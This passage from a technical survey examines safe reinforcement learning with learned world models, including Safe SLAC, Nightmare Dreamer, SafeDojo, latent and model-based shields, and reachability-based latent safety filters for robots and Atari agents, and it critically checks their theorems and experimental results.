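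Safe SLAC's safety results depend even more on the limit. Hogewind and colleagues tested it on six tasks, with three random seeds each and a cost limit of 25. They call a policy safe if its average cost stays below that limit, so an agent that spends 20 steps of every episode in a hazard would count as safe. Safe SLAC stayed below the limit on five of the six tasks and slightly exceeded it on the other, which used a four-legged robot. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate for that task lowered both the cost and the reward. In the box-pushing task, the policy was safe but made little progress, probably because the box blocks the camera's view.

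In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Safe SLAC's cost stopped falling when the limit was 2. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports considerable violations when Safe SLAC was run from images. Hogewind and colleagues prove no bound on Safe SLAC's real cost that could have predicted either result. Their evidence consists of averages over ten test episodes each, and it applies to the limit they used in training.

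### Handing over to a second policy

*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two policies instead of requiring one to both pursue the goal and avoid hazards. A control actor learns to maximize reward, and a safe actor learns to reduce predicted cost while imitating the control actor as closely as it can. To train this imitation, another network learns to tell the two actors' actions apart, and the safe actor learns to produce actions that this network classifies as the control actor's.

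At each step, the agent rolls the model forward with the control actor choosing the actions. It adds the predicted costs of the rollout to the predicted cost of the current state. If the sum is within a budget, the control actor chooses the real action; otherwise, the safe actor does. The agent doesn't scale the sum to the length of an episode or search over hundreds of action sequences, so the decision takes far less computation than SafeDreamer's online planning.

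The agent never rolls out the safe actor's choice, and the algorithm doesn't guarantee that a safe action still exists when the agent switches. Suppose the car is heading for a hazard at 1 m/s and is already 10 centimeters too close to stop. The model correctly predicts that the control actor will drive into the hazard, and the agent switches, but the safe actor can't stop in time either. The agent needed to switch at least a tenth of a second earlier. Whether it switches in time depends on the horizon and the accuracy of the predictions.

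The safe actor's multiplier depends on the real cost averaged over the last 50 steps. As printed, the update rule lowers the multiplier when this average exceeds the budget. It should raise the multiplier, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

Oseni and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks, in which Point or the car moves in a circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a boundary. After a million training steps, the agent had a near-zero cost and did better than agents without a world model, which had trained for ten million. The conclusion describes this result as zero violations, but the reported costs only support the abstract's wording, "nearly zero". They didn't compare the agent with SafeDreamer or any other agent that has a world model, so it's hard to tell how much the second actor contributes. As with SafeDreamer, the evidence is experimental, and no theorem bounds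 the real cost.

### A video world model for robot arms

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same idea to much larger networks. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs movements of a robot arm. The world model is a video generator that predicts the next eight frames from eight proposed movements. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another, the safety head, estimates the probability that the arm touches an obstacle at each step.

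Training takes place entirely in imagined video. For each starting image and instruction, the policy produces 16 imagined attempts, and training favors those with more success and less predicted contact than the others in the group. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. If $\bar c$ is the average cost of the group, the multiplier changes by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+0.05\,(\bar c-0.2)\big).$$

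The multiplier responds only to predicted cost, as in SafeDreamer's background version, and it changes slowly. If the predicted cost is 0.1 above the limit, one update raises the multiplier by 0.005, and training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value matters a lot. On one simulated task, the arm succeeded without touching an obstacle in 38 percent of episodes when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58 percent when it started at 0.2, and 26 percent when it started at 0.6. The designer still has to tune a penalty by trial and error, which the Lagrangian method was supposed to make unnecessary.

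On the same task, the world model predicted an average cost of 0.101 for the selected policy, about half the limit of 0.2. In the simulator, the arm touched an obstacle in 28 percent of episodes. Predicted cost and contact rate are different measures, so these results don't directly contradict each other. *SafeDojo* notes that meeting the limit on predicted cost doesn't establish that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment, and it proves no bound on the gap between predicted and actual cost.

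The main safety measure in *SafeDojo* is safe success, the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task without touching an obstacle. On the obstacle layouts used in training, *SafeDojo* reports 53.25 percent, against 45 percent for SafeVLA, a constrained method without a world model. Most of this difference comes from SafeDojo completing more tasks. Averaged over the 16 tasks, the arm hit an obstacle in about 27 percent of episodes with SafeDojo and 29 percent with SafeVLA. AEGIS, a filter that corrects movements using an explicit geometric description of the obstacles, had collisions in about 18 percent of episodes but completed about half as many tasks as SafeDojo. On new obstacle layouts, SafeDojo and SafeVLA had nearly equal safe success, at 49.62 and 49.50 percent.

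The results on physical robots are more favorable. Over five tasks with ten trials each, the SafeDojo policy completed 38 of 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the obstacle. SafeVLA completed 18 without contact. The training data included real-robot demonstrations, but all of its collisions came from simulation. The results therefore suggest that obstacle avoidance transfers from simulation to real robots, though ten trials per task leave a wide margin of error.

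## Shields that simulate the future in latent space

In the agents described so far, the cost limit is part of the planner or of the policy's training. A shield leaves the policy unchanged and replaces only the actions that fail its check.

### How a classical shield gets its proof

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields from formal verification to reinforcement learning. In one example, a learning agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-liter hot water tank and tries to save energy. Between 1 and 2 liters per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 liter per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

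Before learning starts, a program turns these rules into a game in which the agent picks the valve position and an opponent picks any flow within the stated ranges. The program computes the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, whatever the opponent does. This region is a controlled invariant set, and the shield allows only actions that keep the system inside it. For example, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, since three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill a tank that holds 94 liters.

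The proof works for any learning algorithm because the shield can override every action. The program doesn't need a model of how energy consumption depends on the water level, but it does need the correct ranges for the flows. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent can break the safety rules only after the environment does something the game rules out, such as letting in 3 liters in one second. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still constructs shields this way, from the winning strategy of a known game.

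Nobody can write down such ranges for a stream of camera images. A learned world model can replace the game, but training fits it to what usually happened in the data, while the proof needs a model that includes everything that can happen.

### Looking ahead in the real emulator

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) shield Atari-playing agents by looking ahead in the emulator that runs the game, instead of in a handwritten or learned model. Before each move, the shield searches for sequences of $H$ actions that contain no violation. It then picks the action the agent ranks highest among those that begin such a sequence. With 18 possible actions and $H=5$, there are up to 1.9 million sequences, so the shield tries the agent's own choices first and searches further only if they lead to a violation.

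This look-ahead has no model error, because the emulator is the environment, but it only covers $H$ steps. The guarantee, called bounded safety, is that the agent picks an action that begins a safe sequence of $H$ steps whenever one exists. If none exists, the shield lets the agent's original action through, and the agent still satisfies the definition. A car that needs ten steps to stop would pass a five-step check until it was five steps from the hazard, too late to stop in time.

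Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. Every agent they tested without a shield violated 24 of them. With a shield and a horizon of $H=5$, two of the agents satisfied all the properties for which the fatal mistake always comes within the last ten frames before the violation. But one of the two, DQN, still violated 26 of the 43 properties in every test run. Preventing a miss in Bowling would take a much longer horizon, because the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the bad throw, and the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the horizon.

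### Latent shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, which replaces the emulator with a world model. The method adds a violation predictor, a network that labels each latent state safe or unsafe, to Dreamer's RSSM. The predictor learns from recorded violations and is trained jointly with the rest of the model, using a loss that gives extra weight to unsafe examples.

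1. From the current latent state, it samples $N$ imagined rollouts of $H$ steps. Each begins with the proposed action, and the policy chooses the later actions, with some random noise added.
2. The violation predictor labels every latent state in these rollouts. A rollout with at least one unsafe state counts as a violation.
3. If the share of violations exceeds a threshold, the shield rejects the action and tries others until one passes. If none passes, the agent acts at random.

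Sampling only the futures that the policy is likely to choose saves a lot of computation, but He and colleagues used very few samples. For their grid world, they report 20 rollouts and a threshold of 0.15, so the shield rejects an action if at least four rollouts contain a violation. If the model gives an action a 20 percent chance of a violation, the action will still pass about 41 percent of the time, because three or fewer of the 20 rollouts will contain one.

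An untrained violation predictor may label everything unsafe, in which case the shield blocks exploration and the agent never collects the data that would correct the predictor. He et al. therefore phase the shield in. In the grid world, the shield is off for the first ten episodes, then on in every third episode, then in every second one, and always on after 30 episodes. Agents trained with this schedule earned more reward than agents shielded from the start. However, the schedule leaves the agent unprotected at the start of training, when it knows least.

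In the grid world, the agent sees an image of the whole grid and has to reach targets without entering red squares. On a fixed grid, trained agents averaged 0.30 violations per episode with the latent shield and 2.25 without it. On grids that changed between episodes, they averaged 4.5 and 33.7. The shield helped much less during training on the changing grids, where it reduced total violations only from 15,309 to 14,018. Agents that looked ahead in the real simulator had no violations on either kind of grid. Both methods looked two steps ahead, so the latent shield's remaining violations came from its learned model, its sampling or the time it was switched off.

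He et al. judged the learned dynamics by eye. They gave each agent's model the same first image and ten actions, decoded the predicted latent states into pictures, and found that the latent-shielded agent's were the most accurate. One explanation they give is that the agent with the perfect shield never entered an unsafe state and so had trouble representing one. They state that safety in the true environment is not guaranteed and depends on how well the model captures that environment.

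### Approximate model-based shielding

A random action is a poor response to danger, and a short rollout misses dangers that arise after it ends. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) addressed both problems in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, and later that year they developed the method into approximate model-based shielding (AMBS). The agent has a task policy that maximizes reward and a backup policy that only minimizes predicted cost. Two safety critics estimate the cost that the task policy will incur after a rollout ends.

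At each step, the shield samples 512 rollouts of 15 steps. Each rollout starts with the proposed action and then follows the task policy. The shield adds the rollout's discounted predicted costs to the critics' estimate of later costs, which is meant to extend the look-ahead to 30 steps. A violation has a cost of 10 and a safe state has a cost of 0. A rollout counts as safe if its total is below $10\gamma^{29}$, or about 9.2 with the discount factor of 0.997. If at least 99 percent of the rollouts are safe, the task policy keeps control. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

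The limit of 9.2 makes sense if every predicted cost is either 0 or 10, because any violation within 30 steps then brings the total to at least 9.2. But trained networks also output values in between. A rollout with a predicted cost of 6, which could mean a 60 percent chance of a violation, still counts as safe. If all 512 rollouts are like this, the shield estimates the probability of a violation as zero. Goodall and Belardinelli also use the lower of the two critics' estimates to keep the shield from being overcautious, which makes it more likely to miss violations in this way.

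### The theorem and its assumptions

The 2023 Atari paper proved a bound only for rollouts sampled from the true dynamics and left model error to future work. Goodall and Belardinelli then extended the bound to learned dynamics. Their 2024 version, in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, also covers continuous states and actions.

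Let $\mu$ be the real probability that the task policy, starting from the current state, avoids violations for $n$ steps. Let $\tilde\mu$ be the share of $m$ imagined rollouts that do so. Write $T(\cdot\mid s)$ for the real distribution of the next state under the task policy and $\hat T(\cdot\mid s)$ for the learned one. If

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\hat T(\cdot\mid s)\big)\le\frac{\epsilon^2}{2n^2}\ \text{ for every state } s\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

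then $|\tilde\mu-\mu|\le\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. In their experiments, $\epsilon=0.09$ and the tolerated probability of a violation is 0.1. An estimate of at least 0.99 therefore implies a real probability of at least 0.90 that the task policy stays safe.

The theorem also assumes the following:

- The agent observes the full state. For camera images, the latent state must say as much about the real state as the whole history of images and actions does.
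- The task policy stays fixed during the $n$ steps.
- The shield can tell correctly whether a rollout contains a violation.
- The rollouts are independent samples and cover all $n$ steps. In practice, they cover 15, and the critics stand in for the rest.

The theorem assumes the encoder, dynamics and cost conditions, so it doesn't provide evidence that they hold. Its conclusion is also modest. If an agent had the maximum 10 percent chance of a violation in each of 33 successive 30-step windows, it would finish a 1,000-step episode without a violation only about 3 percent of the time.

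### Sampling error and model error

The two inequalities in the theorem deal with different errors. Sampling error is the difference between the share of rollouts that are safe and the model's probability of staying safe. Model error makes that probability differ from the true probability in the environment.

Hoeffding's inequality takes care of sampling error. For $m$ independent rollouts and the model's own probability $\hat\mu$,

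$$\Pr\big(|\tilde\mu-\hat\mu|\ge\epsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ge\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\ \text{ is enough.}$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, this comes to about 1,060 rollouts. The 99 percent confidence applies to a single check, and a 1,000-step episode has 1,000 checks. For all 1,000 estimates to be within 0.05 with the same confidence, each check needs only about 2,440 rollouts.

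Sampling more rollouts does not correct errors in the world model. Suppose the car has a 30 percent chance of entering a hazard in the next 30 steps, but the chance under its world model is 2 percent because the model overestimates how well the brakes work. A million rollouts would bring the estimate within 0.2 percentage points of 2 percent, which is still about 28 points too low.

The theorem allots half of $\epsilon$ to model error and half to sampling error, which makes the required number of rollouts four times as large as with an exact model. For an error of 0.05, it requires about 4,240 rollouts. At Goodall and Belardinelli's own settings of $\epsilon=0.09$ and $\delta=0.01$, it requires 1,309. They used 512, which would be enough if the model were exact, since about 330 would then suffice, but is too few for the theorem as stated. The 2023 version also has a mistake in its condition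 on the dynamics. It allows a total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event) of $\epsilon/n$ at each step, which can add up to $\epsilon$ over $n$ steps and leave nothing for sampling error. The condition should be $\epsilon/(2n)$.

### Did anyone measure the model error?

Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the learned dynamics are close to the real ones but don't report how close they are. With $\epsilon=0.09$ and $n=30$, the divergence must be at most 0.0000045 in every state. This guarantees that the model's probability for any next-step event is within 0.15 percentage points of the real one. They call the assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may need to hold only in the states that matter for safety.

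They also argue that training DreamerV3 reduces the relevant divergence, because its loss compares the prediction made without the new image with the encoder's output. This is true on average over the recorded data. But DreamerV3 stops reducing this term once it falls below 1 nat (the loss's unit of divergence), which is more than 200,000 times the theorem's limit. The condition could still hold, because the training term can overstate the divergence in the theorem, but a low training loss doesn't show that it holds.

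In a small environment with finitely many states, an agent can learn the transition probabilities by counting outcomes, and the 2023 paper gives a formula for how many tries are enough. For a grid world with four actions and four possible next squares, reaching the required precision with 99 percent confidence takes about 57 million tries of each action in each square. The formula is a worst-case bound, so fewer tries might be enough. There is no such count for images, so the practical alternative is to compare predictions with real observations, as conformal methods do.

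### What makes the backup policy safe?

When the check fails, the theorem no longer applies, because it concerns the task policy. The backup policy takes over without a check of its own. According to the 2024 paper, the agent stays safe if the backup policy has converged, meaning that further training would not improve it. The paper doesn't test this claim separately.

Convergence wouldn't guarantee safety either. The backup policy learns to minimize cost inside the same world model that the shield uses, so if the model doesn't represent a hazard, the shield won't intervene and the backup policy won't have learned to avoid it. As with Nightmare Dreamer, the agent may also hand over control too late. A classical shield prevents this by keeping the agent in the winning region, and reachability filters try to learn a similar region in latent space. If the designer already knows a safe maneuver,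 such as braking, Goodall and Belardinelli's method can use it in place of the learned backup policy.

### Violations in Atari and Safety Gym

In the first Atari experiments, the shield reduced violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. Goodall and Belardinelli then tested AMBS with DreamerV3 on five games. Each agent trained once per game, for ten million steps. The Lagrangian agent is DreamerV3 with an adjustable penalty for violations and no shield.

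| Game | DreamerV3 without a shield | DreamerV3 with AMBS | Lagrangian DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 |

AMBS had fewer violations than the other two agents in every game, and its best scores were similar or better. The improvement ranged from 21 percent in Enduro to 97 percent in KungFuMaster. With one run per agent, it's hard to say how much of the smaller differences is due to chance. In Enduro, Rainbow, an agent with neither a world model nor a shield, had only 108,000 violations.

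Even with AMBS, the Enduro agent averaged 0.4 violations per 30 steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the total includes early training, when all the networks are poor, and steps controlled by the backup policy. But the tolerated probability of 0.1 doesn't describe the agent's overall violation rate.

In Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, the quickest route to the goal often leads through a hazard. With the plain shield, the task policy keeps steering toward the hazard, the backup policy keeps braking, and the agent makes no progress. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore also penalized the task policy for predicted cost during training. The results below are for image observations with the simplest penalty, averaged over five runs.

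| Task | Violations, AMBS with penalty | Violations, Lagrangian DreamerV3 | Return, AMBS with penalty | Return, Lagrangian DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier goal task | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| Point, harder goal task | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| Car, easier goal task | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

After a million training steps, the car still averaged about 11 violations per 1,000-step episode. The two agents differ in both the shield and how they penalize cost, so the comparison doesn't show how much the shield contributed. In a run ten times as long on the easier Point task, the agent with the simplest penalty became unstable, while two agents with more complex penalties were more stable.

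These experiments are a few years old. Nightmare Dreamer, a newer agent that switches between two policies, had nearly zero safety violations, but it was tested on different tasks.

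## Safety filters computed by reachability in latent space

A shield that looks 15 steps ahead may take control too late for the car to stop. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability addresses this by computing in advance the states from which failure is unavoidable. A filter can then step in before the agent enters one of them.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

The method starts from a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative inside the failure set and zero or more outside it. A common choice is the distance to the nearest hazard, counted as negative inside the hazard. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

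$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\;\ell(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

In the earlier example, a car is 40 centimeters from a hazard but needs 50 to stop. Its margin is 0.4. If we ignore steering, the best it can do is brake and stop 10 centimeters inside the hazard, so its value is −0.1. From 60 centimeters away, the value would be 0.1.

A negative value means failure is unavoidable. The states with a value of zero or more form the largest controlled invariant set outside the failure set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) computed this set for a simulated car on a race track. The set shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed increases, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

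Nobody can try out every policy, so programs compute the value recursively. With $s'$ as the next state,

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_{a}V(s')\Big\}.$$

The value is never higher than the current margin or the best value reachable in one step. Unlike a total cost, it depends only on the worst moment, so no number of safe steps can make up for one step inside a hazard.

If the dynamics are known and the state has only a few numbers, a program can solve this equation on a grid. With 50 grid points per number, a state of three numbers needs 125,000 points, and a state of five needs over 300 million. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to approximate the solution for larger problems in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

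### The discounted equation on three states

Reinforcement learning improves an estimate of $V$ by repeatedly inserting it into the right-hand side of the equation above. This can fail because the equation may have many solutions. Suppose a parked car has a margin of 1 and its best action is to stay where it is. The equation becomes $V=\min\{1,V\}$, which holds for $V=1$ but also for $V=0$ and $V=-5$.

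Fisac and colleagues added a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. In the notation for latent states, their equation is

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}V(z')\Big\}.$$

With discounting, the only solution for the parked car is $V=1$. The discounted equation always has exactly one solution, which approaches the original safety value as $\gamma$ approaches 1 (*λ-Reachability*, 2026).

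The following example applies the equation to three states, with $\gamma=0.9$. The margin is 1 outside the hazard and −1 inside it, as if it came from a classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe".

- *Clear*: the car is parked well away from the hazard. It can stay there or speed up, which leads to Committed.
- *Committed*: the car is still outside the hazard but too fast to stop. Every action leads to Hazard.
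- *Hazard*: the car is stuck inside the hazard.

$$V(\text{Hazard})=0.1\,(-1)+0.9\,\min\{-1,\,V(\text{Hazard})\}=-1$$

$$V(\text{Committed})=0.1\,(1)+0.9\,\min\{1,\,-1\}=-0.8$$

$$V(\text{Clear})=0.1\,(1)+0.9\,\min\big\{1,\;\max\{V(\text{Clear}),\,-0.8\}\big\}=1$$

Clear and Committed have the same margin, but their values have opposite signs. A filter that uses the value would stop the car from speeding up.

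Discounting also introduces an error. In this kind of example, if an unavoidable failure is $n$ steps away, the value is $1-2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this is positive when the failure is seven or more steps away, so the filter would treat the car as safe even though it can't avoid failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) sets $\gamma$ to 0.9999, which keeps the value negative for failures up to about 6,900 steps away.

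### The latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy solve the discounted equation inside a world model. Their latent safety filter replaces the true state with the latent state and learns everything else from data.

1. They train a world model on recorded trajectories, some of which include failures.
2. A person or a simulator labels the recorded images as safe or failed. A small network, the failure classifier $\ell_\mu(z)$, learns to give positive outputs for safe latent states and negative outputs for failed ones.
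3. Reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts produces the value function and a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest value. Each rollout starts from the encoding of a recorded observation. In the navigation experiment, rollouts last only 25 steps, to keep them from drifting too far from the data.
4. At run time, the filter predicts the next latent state $\hat z'$ under the action that the task policy proposes. If $V(\hat z')>\epsilon$, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over for that step.

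The classifier's training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}}\max\big(0,\,\delta-\ell_\mu(z)\big)+\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}}\max\big(0,\,\delta+\ell_\mu(z)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number that keeps the classifier from outputting zero for everything. The loss averages the safe and the failed images separately, so even rare failures carry as much weight as safe images, and a classifier can't get a low loss by labeling everything safe.

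The labels mark only failures that have already happened. The value function has to determine from the latent dynamics, without further labels, when a failure became unavoidable.

The latent safety filter needs only a single one-step prediction, whereas Goodall and Belardinelli's shield samples hundreds of rollouts at every step. One prediction is enough because the value function already accounts for later steps. The value is computed on the assumption that the agent will act as safely as possible after this step, so an accurate value function triggers the switch to the fallback policy while that policy can still prevent the failure.

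Even with an exact solution for the value function, the filter can accept risky states when the latent dynamics are random, because the equation averages the value over the possible next states. Suppose the best action leads to a state with value 1 with 90 percent probability and otherwise to a state with value −1, where failure is unavoidable. The average is 0.8, so the filter treats the current state as safe despite the 10 percent chance of failure under its own model. Nakamura and colleagues mention that taking the worst of several sampled next states would be more cautious.

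### Comparison with a filter that has the true state

In the first experiment, a simulated car moves at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer. It must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The latent filter receives the car's heading and an image of the scene, and its world model was trained on 2,000 trajectories of random driving.

Nakamura and colleagues trained a second filter with the same reinforcement learning method but gave it the true state, dynamics and margin. Because the state consists of only three numbers, they could compute the correct value on a grid and use it to grade both filters.

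| Measure | Filter with the true state | Latent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states labeled safe (share of all states) | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe states labeled unsafe (share of all states) | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| F1 score (1 means no errors) | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Starts from which the fallback policy stayed safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The two filters did about equally well. The latent filter missed 1.4 percent of the states from which a collision is unavoidable, against 5 percent for the filter with the true state, but it raised more false alarms. A perfect controller would have stayed safe from all 250 starts. The filter with the true state failed from four of them. It uses no world model, so those failures come from the approximate solution of the equation.

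The task is easy for a world model because the obstacle never moves, the speed is constant, and a sensor supplies the heading, so the model has little to infer beyond the car's position. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with continuous steering and only images as observations. The latent filter's fallback policy stayed safe from 90.8 percent of the starts, compared with 96.0 percent for a filter given the true state.

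Nakamura and colleagues also trained a world model on data without any right turns. The resulting filter labeled states unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This error was cautious, because the model was missing a way for the car to escape. Missing data can also make a filter overconfident. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The car still hit the obstacle with the latent safety filter running.

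### Toppling blocks and spilled candy

An engineer can write the margin for a collision with a known obstacle as a distance. Nakamura and colleagues focused mainly on failures that are easy to see but hard to express as a formula.

In a simulated task, a robot arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the value function flagged failure as unavoidable at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, the last step, when they had fallen.

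The task policy was a DreamerV3 agent whose reward already included a penalty for toppled blocks. The researchers ran it 50 times with each filter. SQRL, the alternative filter, learns to estimate the risk of failure and blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
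| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent safety filter reduced failures without making the robot abandon the task. But an exact filter would have had no failures, provided that each run started from a state where success was still possible. The experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining 20 percent is due to the world model, the classifier or the value function.

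A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The cameras can't show where the candy is inside the bag. The researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill, and one researcher spent about two and a half hours labeling the images.

To get a task policy that would often fail, they trained a network on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the bag from the inside, so nothing fell out. With an open bag and no filter, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it lost a single Skittle. A better policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter doesn't interfere much when it isn't needed.

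The researchers then replayed a movement known to cause spills, using bags absent from the model's training data. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in two other colors and when a black cloth covered the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. M&M's bags are stiffer than Skittles bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized them as similar objects, while the latent dynamics had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

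### What the classical proof requires

The safety of the classical filter has a short proof. Suppose $V$ solves the undiscounted equation exactly and the agent is in a state with $V(s)\ge 0$. The margin is also at least zero, so the agent isn't in the failure set. At least one action leads to a next state whose value is no lower than the current one, and the fallback policy takes it. The filter allows the task policy's action only if it also leads to a value of at least zero. The agent therefore stays in the safe set at every step, whatever the task policy proposes.

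The proof relies on three things that the learned version lacks.

- *Exact dynamics.* The filter has to know which state an action leads to. If the predicted next state has a value of 0.5 but the real one has a value of −0.2, the filter lets through an action that makes failure unavoidable, and no fallback policy can undo it.
- *A correct failure set.* The margin must be negative for every real failure. If the classifier misses one kind of failure, the fallback policy may steer toward it as a safe place to go.
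- *A value function that solves the equation.* In the navigation experiment, the latent state has 544 numbers. Even with two grid points for each, the grid would have more than $10^{160}$ points. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate solution but gives no bound on its error.

The proof assumes the dynamics, cost and solution conditions, and also that the filter has access to the true state. A threshold $\epsilon$ above zero leaves room for small errors. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in the block task and 0.3 on the real robot, but they did not derive either value from a measured model error. They write that their implementation has no formal assurances because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine.

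If the dynamics are known, a designer can check the solution afterwards. In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) learn a value function and then certify it for all disturbances within stated bounds. They tested the method on a racing drone with a 12-dimensional state. On learned latent dynamics, the same kind of check would certify only the model, as Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) also point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. Theorems that extend a certificate to the real system require an extra margin for model error. UNISafe, a later filter, treats latent states where the model is too uncertain as failures.

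### Smooth corrections with a latent control barrier function

A switching filter either accepts an action or replaces it completely. For the bag of Skittles, this can mean that nothing spills because the robot never lifts the bag. Control barrier functions allow smaller corrections. A function $B$ that is negative on the failure set is a discrete-time control barrier function if, from every state, some action satisfies

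$$B(s')\ge\alpha B(s),\qquad 0\le\alpha<1.$$

Of the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the action the task policy proposed. With $\alpha=0.9$, $B$ may fall by at most 10 percent per step. If $B$ is the car's clearance, a car with 1 meter left must still have at least 90 centimeters after the next step. The car therefore slows down gradually as it approaches a hazard.

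An exact safety value function meets this condition wherever it is positive, because the best action never lowers it. However, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that reusing the value function of a latent safety filter works poorly, mainly because of the failure classifier.

In the three-state example, the margin is 1 everywhere outside the hazard, so any state from which the car can still escape has a value of about 1, however close the hazard is. The condition on $B$ then rules out almost nothing until the last moment, when the value drops from about 1 to about −1 in a single step. In practice, the smooth filter therefore intervenes abruptly at the last moment instead of gradually as the car approaches the hazard.

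The researchers also prove a bound. Let $L_\ell$ be the steepest slope of the margin function, $L_V$ that of the value function, and $L_f$ the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If $\gamma L_f<1$, then

$$L_V\le L_\ell\cdot\max\Big\{1,\;\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}.$$

A smooth margin therefore gives a smooth value function. The example shows that a steep margin can give a steep value function, but the theorem doesn't prove that it always does. The condition is also strict, since with $\gamma=0.9999$ a step may stretch distances by only about 0.01 percent.

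Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues add a gradient penalty to the classifier's training loss to get a smoother margin. The penalty pushes the classifier's output to change at a steady rate along straight lines between failed and safe latent states. The labels are still only "safe" or "failed".

Earlier filters learned their value functions mostly from the fallback policy's actions. A smooth filter has to judge actions close to those of the task policy, so half of the rollouts used to train its value function come from a task policy.

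They tested the method on the Skittles task with a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to grasp the bag. Each row covers 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function without gradient penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function with gradient penalty | 0% | 20% | 80% |

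The switching filter prevented the spills but completed no more lifts than the policy alone. With the gradient penalty, the filter guided the robot to a safe lift in most of those cases. Sixty trials without a spill can't rule out a spill rate of a few percent. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues say that this filter can't have a formal guarantee either, because of its learned components.

### AnySafe: a constraint given as an image

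Both filters have a fixed failure set, so the designer has to relabel images and retrain the filter to forbid a different outcome. AnySafe instead accepts an image of the unwanted outcome at run time. For example, a user can show a robot a picture of chocolates in one part of a table, and the robot will avoid sweeping them there.

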